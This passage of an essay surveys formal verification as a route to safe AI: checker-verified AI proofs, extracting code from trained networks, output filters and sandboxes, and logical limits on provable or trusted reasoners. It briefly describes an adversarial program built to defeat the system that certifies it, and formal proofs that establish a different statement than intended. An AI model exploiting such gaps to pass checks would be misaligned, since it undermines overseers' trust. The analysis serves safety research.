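Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the compilation, the axiom check and the nanoda run. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers supplied with Lean accepted the shorter proof after a five-hour run.

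Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but are still working out why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one central inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them. This is a serious obstacle for mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere, though not for anyone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.

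The success proves that one answer is correct, but it does not prove that Claude is competent, so Claude could still fail on the next problem.

### Proving the intended statement

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already agreed on a formal statement. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a new formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement would be false.

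A Lean expert would spot that mistake in seconds, but many statements depend on far more code. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem, famous for its long proof, that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena Project knew of nobody who had carefully checked all of these definitions. It considered the proof itself the best evidence that they were right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable.

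Some formal proofs establish a different theorem from the paper's main one. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, of which about 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw that it passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

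The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people wanted. Paulson's 2022 essay says this problem is worse outside mathematics, because formal definitions never match the real world exactly. A learned system whose output is checked this way can therefore be trusted only on questions that people can state formally and correctly.

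### Turning a trained network into verified code

A checker controls which answers people accept, but the learned system still has to run and could do damage in other ways. The Xena Project's author compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in an isolated environment because AI-generated code could, in theory, delete every file on the machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to run what powerful neural networks have learned as verified conventional code, and never deploy the networks themselves. People would write the specification with AI's help, and computers would run only programs that came with a valid proof, an idea called proof-carrying code that George Necula developed in the 1990s. The algorithm for the code could come from a system that explains its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down an equation, or from a second AI that examines the first one's weights.

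Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything less than a proof is unsafe. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a sufficiently clever attacker may find it. This is right in principle, because checking every state would prove any true property. But the proof might be too long for any computer to write, so not having found one is only weak evidence of danger.

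Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues tried the second route on small networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. One network learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each possible pair of bits (the digit to write down and the digit to carry). The method replaced each cluster with its pair of bits, tabulated how the network moved between them, and searched for the shortest formulas that fitted the table.

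Other networks had learned to store whole numbers in a scaled and shifted form. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, and the states can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method produced a correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks on lists of whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 but missed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The researchers had excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, and they tested the programs but did not prove any of them correct.

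*Weights to Code* (2026) extracted programs from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The programs had 22 to 31 lines for one-layer models and performed tasks about as simple as adding the last two numbers in a sequence. Extraction gave a valid program for all three tasks in every run when the layer had two attention heads, which look back at earlier items, and one additional processing block. It always failed without attention heads.

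In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute gave Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 20,486 weights of a larger network, which plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The models could analyse the weights but could not run the network. Within about six minutes, each had written a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both models found that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer then moves the paddle there.

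But Astra had written this network's weights directly from a plan for playing the game, without any training, and had left all but 815 of them at zero. Training usually gives nearly every weight some small value, which makes the plan much harder to find. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out from the weights where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. For trained networks, these experiments produced only short programs for simple operations. Even a small language model has about a hundred thousand times as many weights as the Breakout network.

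### Could explicit code keep up with machine learning?

Better tools might close that gap, but some researchers doubt that the result would be competitive. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes explicit software wherever it beats machine learning, but does not expect it to outperform machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. People would still need a way to deal with the risks of the learned systems that perform those tasks. Verified tools would also become agents, since a user needs only a few lines of code to repeatedly ask one for the best next action and have a robot carry it out.

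Stockfish's history in chess supports the first objection, since a small trained network easily beat a formula that experts had refined for years. Handwriting recognition gives a more direct test. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without seeing any images from the dataset. Astra designed detectors for strokes, bars and loops, and its three networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%. Astra had to write every weight in a single reply and could not test anything, so it would probably do better with a program that it could run and correct.

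Tegmark thinks this kind of difficulty will shrink. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he points out that cats cannot write down any of what they know, while people can put a modest fraction of their knowledge into code. He conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at expressing what they know this way. Recent models fit the trend, at least on small networks. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed when asked what a network did, while Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 correctly.

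The amount of knowledge left in the network can grow even as the exported fraction grows. If a system contains ten units of knowledge and exports half, five are left. If a later system contains a hundred and exports 80%, twenty are left, and developers who keep using the network have a larger advantage than before. The conjecture helps most if the fraction approaches 100%, or if the remainder contains little that people need.

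When a task in the remainder has a formal statement, the learned system can keep doing it while a checker verifies its answers. Recognising a handwritten 7 has no such statement. Even if someone extracted perfectly readable code from the trained network, they could prove only that the code gives the same answers as the network, including the 3% that are wrong.

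## What can programs do that provable programs cannot?

Even if people had the labour and computing time to write proofs of any length, requiring a proof for every program would exclude some programs that work. Logicians have measured this loss in several ways, starting with one of the simplest properties of a program, that it always halts.

### Languages in which every program halts

Most programming languages allow loops that never end. A total language allows only programs that halt on every input. Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) proposed a total language in which a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input. For example, a program may compute the factorial of 5 by multiplying 5 by the factorial of 4, and so on down to 0. The compiler can enforce this rule by inspecting the program's text, so programmers don't have to prove that their programs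 halt. The language of the proof assistant Rocq is also total.

No total language can express every function that always halts. The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose we list all the programs in the language that turn one whole number into another, ordered by length and then alphabetically. We can then define a new function *f*, where *f*(*n*) is the result of running program *n* on the input *n* and adding 1.

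| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Program 1 | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| *f* | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The function *f* differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on, so no program in the list computes it. Yet *f* is computable and always halts, because every program in the list halts on every input.

This argument doesn't work against ordinary languages, where program *n* may run forever on input *n*. In that case *f* also runs forever, and there is no contradiction. A later essay, *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006), concludes that a language can express everything computable only if it also allows programs that never finish.

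A program for *f* would have to run any program in the language, given its number. Such a program is called an interpreter, so a total language cannot express its own interpreter. This limit depends on representing programs as numbers or plain text. *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Bauer, 2016) showed that practically any total language has a self-interpreter under the looser definition that Brown and Palsberg used, though the language still cannot express *f*.

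Turner thought programmers could accept the loss. His language can express every function that can be proved to always halt in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication. He estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit his rule, and he found ways to rewrite many of the others without slowing them down.

A programmer can also use a known time limit to make a program follow the rule. If the program needs at most *n*³ steps on input *n*, the programmer can add a counter that starts at *n*³ and falls by 1 at each step, so that every call has a smaller counter. A function can therefore be missing from Turner's language only if every program for it exceeds, on some inputs, every time limit the language can compute. Those limits include 2ⁿ and functions that grow far faster, so no real computer could finish computing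 the missing functions on large inputs.

### Blum's theorem on program length

A total language may be able to express a function but need an extremely long program to do it. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, and Robert Harper's *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains the result. For any total language and any computable factor, however fast it grows with program length, the language can express some function whose shortest program in that language is longer than its shortest unrestricted program by at least that factor.

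Suppose we run every program of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters in the total language on the input 0, and let *M* be the largest result plus 1. None of these programs outputs *M*, because their outputs are all smaller. The total language can still express *M*, if only by writing out its digits, but the shortest program that does so has more than 10¹⁰⁰ characters, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

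A program in an unrestricted language can include an interpreter for a total language, in which every program halts. It can then run every total program of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters and output 1 more than the largest result. This might take a few thousand lines, but any total program that outputs the same number must be longer than 10¹⁰⁰ characters. Raising the limit to something far larger adds only a few characters to the unrestricted program, while the shortest total program with the same output must exceed the new limit.

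The unrestricted program always halts, but nothing in its code guarantees this. It halts because all the programs it runs come from a total language. Harper says the lengths differ because a program in a total language has to include the proof that it halts.

He gives the everyday example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Starting from 21 and 15, the pairs are 6 and 15, 6 and 9, 6 and 3, and then 3 and 3, which gives 3. This always halts because the sum of the two numbers falls at every step. But Gödel's System T, a simple total language, has only loops that count down by ones. A programmer has to build the subtraction method around such a loop, which makes the code longer and slower.

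Harper proposes keeping the proof beside the code, as the proof assistant NuPRL does, so that the code can be short and run at full speed. However, this only moves the extra length into the proof. If every program must come with a checkable proof that it halts, the programs and proofs together form a total language. Blum's theorem then applies to their combined length, which must be enormous for some functions that have short programs.

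Rewriting an existing program in a restricted language doesn't avoid the work of proof either. Todd Veldhuizen shows in *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* that if each step of the rewriting provably preserves what the program does, the whole process is at least as hard as proving that the original program has the required property.

Blum's theorem shows only that bad cases exist, and *M* is both useless and impossible to compute in practice. Harper accepts that such cases might never arise in ordinary programming but thinks it risky to fix the permitted halting arguments in advance. For example, the Collatz procedure takes only a few lines of code, but mathematicians spent decades trying to prove that it always reaches 1.

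### Goodstein sequences

The diagonal argument also applies to programs that come with halting proofs. If a formal system never proves that a program halts when it doesn't, some always-halting programs have no halting proof in that system. The function *f* is an artificial example, but Reuben Goodstein described a more natural one in 1944.

To build a Goodstein sequence, write a number in base 2, including any exponents. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

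| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for an extremely long time. The sequence eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has about 121 million digits.

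Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, sets out Goodstein's proof that every such sequence reaches 0. The last column of the table replaces the base with ω, an infinite number larger than every whole number. Changing the base has no effect on this column, since 3 and 4 both become ω. Subtracting 1 always makes the expression smaller. In the last row, for example, a 5 replaces one ω, but ω is larger than any whole number. These expressions are called ordinals, and a theorem of set theory states that ordinals cannot keep getting smaller forever. The sequence must therefore end, and it can end only at 0.

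A program that follows a Goodstein sequence and counts the steps takes only a few lines. There is a proof that it always halts, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Cichon found another proof of their result a year later, which Rathjen describes. Logicians know how fast a function can grow if Peano arithmetic can prove that a program computing it always halts. The number of steps in a Goodstein sequence, as a function of the starting number, eventually outgrows all such functions.

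Peano arithmetic can still prove that the sequence from any particular number reaches 0, because a complete record of the sequence would be a proof. But it has no single proof that covers every starting number.

Stronger axioms can prove that Goodstein's original sequences always end, but they also have limits. *Fast Goodstein Walks* (2021) describes a faster-growing version that always ends, although Kripke–Platek set theory, which is stronger than Peano arithmetic, cannot prove that it does. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) gives a similar result for ID₂, a still stronger theory.

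### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Even when a formal system can prove a statement, the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write. Gödel found in 1936 that a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. His method uses a statement like this one:

"Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex of symbols."

A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Suppose there were such a proof. The statement would then be false, and Peano arithmetic could also prove it false, because the short proof can be checked step by step. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true.

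Peano arithmetic can also prove the statement, by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof. But since the statement is true, any proof of it in Peano arithmetic must have at least a googolplex symbols. Set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can use the argument in the previous paragraph, which takes a few pages when written out in full.

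Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák quantified a similar effect, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. They considered the statement that a system has no proof of a contradiction using *m* or fewer symbols. The system can prove this about itself, but the proof needs at least *m* to the power ε symbols, for some fixed positive ε. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) points out that a stronger system, one that can prove the first consistent, needs a proof only about as long as *m* written in digits. If *m* were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε were one-tenth, the first system's proof would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, while the stronger system's would need perhaps a few thousand.

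Adding axioms doesn't always help this much. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports that Caldon and Ignjatovič found that some proofs become shorter by more than any exponential when a basic system of arithmetic can use induction on a wider class of statements. Moving to systems that can also refer to sets of numbers did not shorten proofs significantly further.

A hand-built reasoner should therefore work in a strong formal system, even though this means relying on more axioms. Lean already does this, since its logic assumes more than ZFC. The choice of system matters most for a program that must find a proof before it can act, such as the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

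### Unprovable copies of ordinary programs

It is easy to write a program that a given system cannot prove correct. Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, showed how to make one from any existing program *p*, such as a primality test. They first choose a formal system, which could be ZFC, and assume that it proves nothing false about arithmetic. When *p* always halts, their new program *q* works as follows on an input *x*:

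1. It searches for a proof in the chosen system that *q* and *p* always give the same output. The search time is limited but increases with *x*.
2. If it finds a proof, it outputs *p*(*x*) + 1.
3. Otherwise, it outputs *p*(*x*).

If the system had such a proof, *q* would find it on every large enough input and give a different output from *p*, so the system would have proved something false. No such proof can exist, so *q* never reaches the second step and always gives the same output as *p*. The chosen system cannot prove this conclusion, even though the argument for it is short.

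The new program, *q*, is almost as short and fast as the original, *p*. Every program therefore has an equivalent that the chosen system cannot prove equivalent to it. But excluding *q* would not reduce capability, because *p* does the same job. Requiring proof reduces capability only if some unprovable program can do something that no provable program can.

### Legg's limit on simple predictors

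In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) found a similar limitation for programs that learn. He studied predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next bit. A predictor may use unlimited time and memory, but it must always halt and give a guess. It learns a sequence if it guesses every bit correctly after some point. Legg considered only sequences that some program can generate.

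The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The complexity of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Changing the programming language changes either complexity by at most a fixed amount.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. Legg asked whether a simple predictor could learn every sequence up to some high complexity *n*.

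Legg first showed that every predictor has a sequence that it always gets wrong (Lemma 3.3). Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, a predictor might guess 0 at first and then always repeat the last bit it saw. It gets every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong, even though that sequence is easy to predict.

A program can generate the defeating sequence by running the predictor and flipping its guesses. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most the predictor's complexity plus a constant *c* for the flipping.

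Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The sequence that defeats it must then have complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity must be more than *n* − *c* (Theorem 4.3). If *c* were 200 bits, a predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would have complexity above 9,800 bits.

Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because a program can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a short mathematical rule, learns every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out.

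This theorem applies to both hand-built and learned programs, whether or not they have proofs. If a training procedure produced such a predictor, the procedure and its data would together describe the predictor, so they would also have to contain about *n* bits.

### The predictor that needs an unknown count

A predictor only slightly larger than this minimum is enough (Lemma 4.2). It needs one piece of information, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing bits forever. Legg calls this number *h*. Suppose there were only five programs of up to *n* bits:

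- A prints 0000… forever.
- B prints 0101… forever.
- C prints 0110 and stops.
- D prints 10 and stops.
- E runs forever without printing anything.

Here *h* is 2. After reading *k* bits of a sequence, the predictor runs all five programs in parallel until two of them have each printed *k* + 1 bits. It then finds one of these two whose first *k* bits match the sequence, and predicts that program's next bit. At first C may be one of the two, which can cause mistakes. Once the predictor has read four bits, only A and B can print *k* + 1 bits, so from then on it predicts either of their sequences correctly.

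The method works only with the right count. If the predictor used a count of 3, then after four bits it would wait forever for a third program. With a count of 1, it would use only the first program to finish. If that were always A, it would never learn to predict B's sequence.

For larger *n*, *h* is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, so it takes about *n* + 1 bits to write down. Legg's predictor is at most *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits long, plus a constant. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits plus the constant.

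No program can calculate *h* for every *n*. If one could, the predictor could contain that program and calculate *h*. It would then need only a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, or ten bits for *n* = 1,000. For large *n*, this total is far less than the *n* − *c* bits that Theorem 4.3 requires.

The right predictor is hard to identify, but it is on a list that is easy to describe. The list has one candidate for each possible value of *h*, or about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates for *n* = 1,000. The candidate with the correct value of *h* learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000.

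### Why nobody can prove that it works

Legg's last theorem is that beyond some value of *n*, no predictor can be proved to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* (Theorem 7.1). This holds for predictors of any design, including those not yet invented.

The proof uses a program that goes through all the proofs in a chosen formal system in order. When the program finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, it prints that predictor and stops. The program consists of a proof checker, a loop and the number *n*, so its length is a constant plus about log₂ *n* bits.

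If the search succeeds, the search program is a short description of the predictor it prints, so that predictor has low complexity. But by Theorem 4.3, the predictor's complexity must be more than *n* − *c*. If *c* were 200 bits and the checker and loop took 800, these two requirements would conflict for every *n* above about 1,010. For those values of *n*, the search cannot succeed, so the system contains no such proof.

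The search might run longer than the age of the universe, but that doesn't make the program longer. The program can be very short because its code doesn't contain the reason it halts. Legg modelled the argument on Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes that Chaitin's proof relies on a similar search program and links this to Blum's work.

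Legg states the theorem for any consistent formal system that can express claims about predictors. The argument also requires the predictor to be as powerful as the system proves it to be, which is guaranteed if the system proves nothing false. If the system can prove Theorem 4.3, consistency is enough, because a proof that so simple a predictor was so powerful would contradict that theorem.

Legg puts the threshold for *n* on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, but gives no calculation. It would probably be higher in an everyday programming language. Metamath's 300-line proof checker, for example, might come to 80,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes, which is still much smaller than most software.

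Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The same limits apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn rewards, because the program has to predict which actions will earn them.

Experiments could not identify the right predictor either. Legg's definition allows any finite number of mistakes, so a predictor might still learn the sequence after failing a million times in a row, or fail later after a million successes. Developers who don't require a proof can use a candidate that happens to be right, but they cannot know that it is.

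### How much the theorem matters in practice

Legg also showed that some individual sequences need a complex predictor (Theorem 6.1). Suppose a program runs every predictor shorter than *n* bits and always copies the one with the fewest mistakes so far. By Lemma 3.3, there is a sequence that this program predicts wrongly at every step. On that sequence, the predictor being copied makes another mistake each time. No predictor can stop at five mistakes, because the others would eventually have more than five, and the program would then copy that predictor and be wrong again. So no predictor shorter than *n* bits learns the sequence.

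Such sequences are practically impossible to compute. Lemma 6.2 shows why by describing a short predictor that, after seeing *n* bits, runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and discards those whose output doesn't match the sequence so far or doesn't extend beyond it. The predictor then uses the next bit of the first remaining program's output as its guess.

Suppose a program generates a sequence and, from some point on, prints the *n*th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That program will eventually be on the predictor's list and stay there. Any earlier program on the list that generates a different sequence will eventually print a wrong bit or run out of time, and once all of these have failed, the predictor is always right.

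This proves the competence of a one-page program on sequences of any complexity, as long as some program can generate them within the time limit. The limit can be much higher than 2ⁿ. Any program that generates a sequence needing a complex predictor must therefore exceed the limit again and again. A program that exceeded it at the 300th bit would have taken at least 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. The competence that Legg proved unprovable includes the ability to learn such sequences, which no real computer could generate for long.

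The provable predictor is just as impractical. After reading 40 bits, it may need about 5 × 10²⁴ steps to make its next guess, which would take about 150,000 years at a trillion steps a second. Legg recognised that a realistic theory would have to limit both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and account for how quickly a predictor learns. He expected such a theory to be much harder to analyse.

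Part of the result carries over to realistic time limits. A program can defeat a predictor by running it and flipping each guess, and flipping a bit takes almost no time. A predictor that takes a second per guess will therefore fail on some sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to generate. So no practical system can learn everything that a slightly slower program can generate. This leaves open whether people could prove a practical predictor competent on the much narrower range of sequences they care about.

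### Proving safety without proving competence

Legg's Theorem 7.1 does not rule out proofs of other properties. For example, a short proof can show that every candidate in the list of 2¹⁰⁰¹ predictors outputs only a 0 or a 1, even if the right value of *h* is unknown. If a programmer adds a clock that makes the predictor guess 0 after a fixed number of steps, it is also easy to prove that every candidate always halts, though the clock may stop the predictor from learning some sequences.

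*Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* gives a more general method that works when a program can test whether each output is safe. A filter checks every output and replaces any unsafe one with a safe default. As with a proof checker, only the filter has to be trusted. The filter doesn't change the outputs of a program whose outputs were already safe, so requiring it excludes no safe function.

It is much harder to guarantee that a program is safe and also always gives an answer. If there are at least two safe outputs, no language can express every function that meets both requirements and exclude every program that fails either. The proof is another diagonal argument, in which the new function runs program *n* on input *n* and returns a different safe output instead of adding 1.

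A filter of this kind could keep a robot arm below a speed limit whatever program controlled the arm, but the proof would also hold for a program that never moved the arm.

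## Do undecidability theorems rule out a verified general reasoner?

In his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Alan Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that several theorems amount to almost exactly this. He was thinking of logical systems in which no program can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A program can confirm that a formula is provable by trying every possible proof until it finds one, but if the formula is unprovable, the search may never end. A machine that is never wrong must therefore leave some questions unanswered. According to the argument, a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually reach an answer.

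Turing thought this comparison was unfair to the machine. Mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, and nobody holds these against them. If people allowed a machine occasional wrong answers too, the theorems would set no limit on its intelligence.

A verified reasoner can make wrong guesses as long as it doesn't give them as answers. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes a letter from about 1940 in which Turing described mathematicians as hitting on a proof and then checking it. Work on the Riemann hypothesis followed this pattern, with Claude proposing proofs and Lean checking them. Such a combination can be intelligent without asserting anything false, as long as it is allowed to answer "don't know".

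### A program that halts because the system does not certify it

Panigrahy and Sharan proved a theorem, close to Turing's remark, that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The systems they consider either answer a question or say "don't know". Such a system is accurate if every answer it could give, whatever random choices it makes, is correct. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, whether they rely on a proof or on a good record in tests. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

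In the simplest version, A makes no random choices, always finishes, and answers questions about whether programs halt on every input. The proof uses this program, G:

```
program G:
    run A on the question "Does G always halt?"
    if A answers "yes":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

G contains a copy of A and can read its own code from the computer's memory. If A answers "yes", G loops forever, and if A answers "no", G halts, so both answers are wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and G then halts every time. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G always halts, but A can never answer "yes".

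The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or might run forever. In this version, G's input is a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. G checks the record step by step, which takes finite time even if A might not finish. If the record is valid and ends with A certifying that P always halts, G runs P on the same input and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise, G returns 0.

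If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified P. If a valid record of A certifying G existed, then G, given its own code and that record as input, would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. So no such record exists, and A cannot certify G, whatever random choices it makes.

Real computers have limited time and memory, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. In this version, the program runs A on the question "Will this program still be running after *T* steps?" and stops immediately if the answer is "yes". A quick "yes" would be wrong, because the program would then stop before step *T*. A can answer correctly only if it takes almost *T* steps. If *T* were 10²⁰, A would need about three years on a computer that performed a trillion steps a second, while a person who trusted A could work out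 the answer in minutes. The same argument applies to finding a route through a network of *T* points, because each point can stand for one state of the program.

It also applies to safety. A program can run A to check whether the program itself is harmless, then do something harmful if A returns "yes" and do nothing otherwise. If A is accurate, the program is harmless, but A cannot certify it. This version assumes that A always finishes and that running A is itself harmless.

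### Systems that give probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems allowed some error. Suppose A makes random choices and answers "halts" with probability *p*. They call A calibrated if, whenever *p* is above zero, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of *p*. The same rule applies to the answer "does not halt".

They construct a program that repeatedly runs A on the program's own code until a statistical test indicates whether *p* is above or below one-half. The program then loops forever if *p* seems to be above one-half and stops if it seems to be below. The test has at most a 1% chance of picking the wrong side. If *p* is exactly one-half, the test will probably never finish.

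| Probability that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | No |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Possibly |

A calibrated system can therefore never answer "halts", even though the program almost certainly halts. This standard of calibration is stricter than the usual one, which a weather forecaster meets if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A system that met only the usual standard could still be badly wrong about one specially constructed program.

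### Where the human advantage comes from

A person who proves that G halts assumes that A is accurate, a premise A does not have. Giving A this premise would not help. If A used it to conclude that G always halts and answered "yes", G would loop forever and A would no longer be accurate. Löb's theorem generalizes this obstacle.

The premise that A is accurate may also be false. If A has an undiscovered bug that makes it certify G, then G loops forever, and everyone who trusted A has "proved" something untrue. If people trust A because it has passed a million tests, those tests are also their only evidence that G halts. If they have proved that A is accurate, their proof must rest on an assumption that A cannot establish. For example, the soundness proof for the Lean checker con-leche assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. A second system given such an assumption could certify G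 just as people do.

Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this reply. The second system would have a troublesome program of its own, which a third system could certify, and so on without end. But the same thing happens to people. Suppose a program emails a logician, Alice, to ask whether it always halts, waits a day, and loops forever if she replies "yes". If Alice never says anything false, she cannot reply "yes". Colleagues who trust her can prove and say that the program halts, so by the paper's definition Alice is not a human-level reasoner.

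G is also a very unusual program, because it contains the system that judges it and does the opposite of what that system answers. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems also rest on special cases, yet established limits of mathematics and computation. They add that programs may plausibly call a general-purpose system that is also judging them. Ordinary software already calls language models, but its developers have no reason to make it contradict the models' judgments about its code. An attacker could write a program that did, and an accurate system would answer "don't know", which rarely does much harm.

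The definition of human-level also matters. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it with an analogy to chess, arguing that a system that cannot solve positions most players find easy would lack some part of human thinking. They note that leading chess engines still misjudge some positions that experts understand. By this standard, Stockfish is not human-level at chess, although it can beat every human player. A verified reasoner could likewise be far more capable than people at science or engineering and still fail the definition because of G.

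### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's own view

For any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a true statement that the system cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that this statement is true, so human minds can do something that no machine can. Copeland notes that the logician Emil Post had anticipated this argument by 1921.

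The argument requires people to know that the system is consistent. They have good reason to believe this of Peano arithmetic, but a system that captured all of a mathematician's reasoning would be so complicated that the mathematician could hardly be sure it was consistent. Turing replied in 1950 that although each machine had proven limits, people had only asserted that the human intellect had none.

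Human error is another point of dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing thought after the war that mathematicians are fallible, so Gödel's theorem gives them no advantage over a machine that also makes mistakes. The logician Martin Davis agrees. Penrose considers human error irrelevant because he believes mathematical truths exist independently of anyone's attempts to find them.

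Copeland points out a further weakness, which Penrose acknowledged. Logicians study imaginary "oracle machines", which can look up the answers to problems that no program can solve, such as the halting problem. Penrose's argument applies just as well to these machines, so it would show that the mind is more powerful than any of them, a conclusion Penrose called "rather alarming".

Gödel, more cautiously, thought that some theorem-proving machine might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition, but that nobody could prove this, or even prove that all its theorems were correct. His reasoning applies to verified reasoners. Suppose a machine works in a fixed formal system and can prove everything that mathematicians can. If mathematicians could prove that system consistent, so could the machine, but by the second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.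 So if mathematicians can verify a machine, they can also prove at least one theorem that it cannot.

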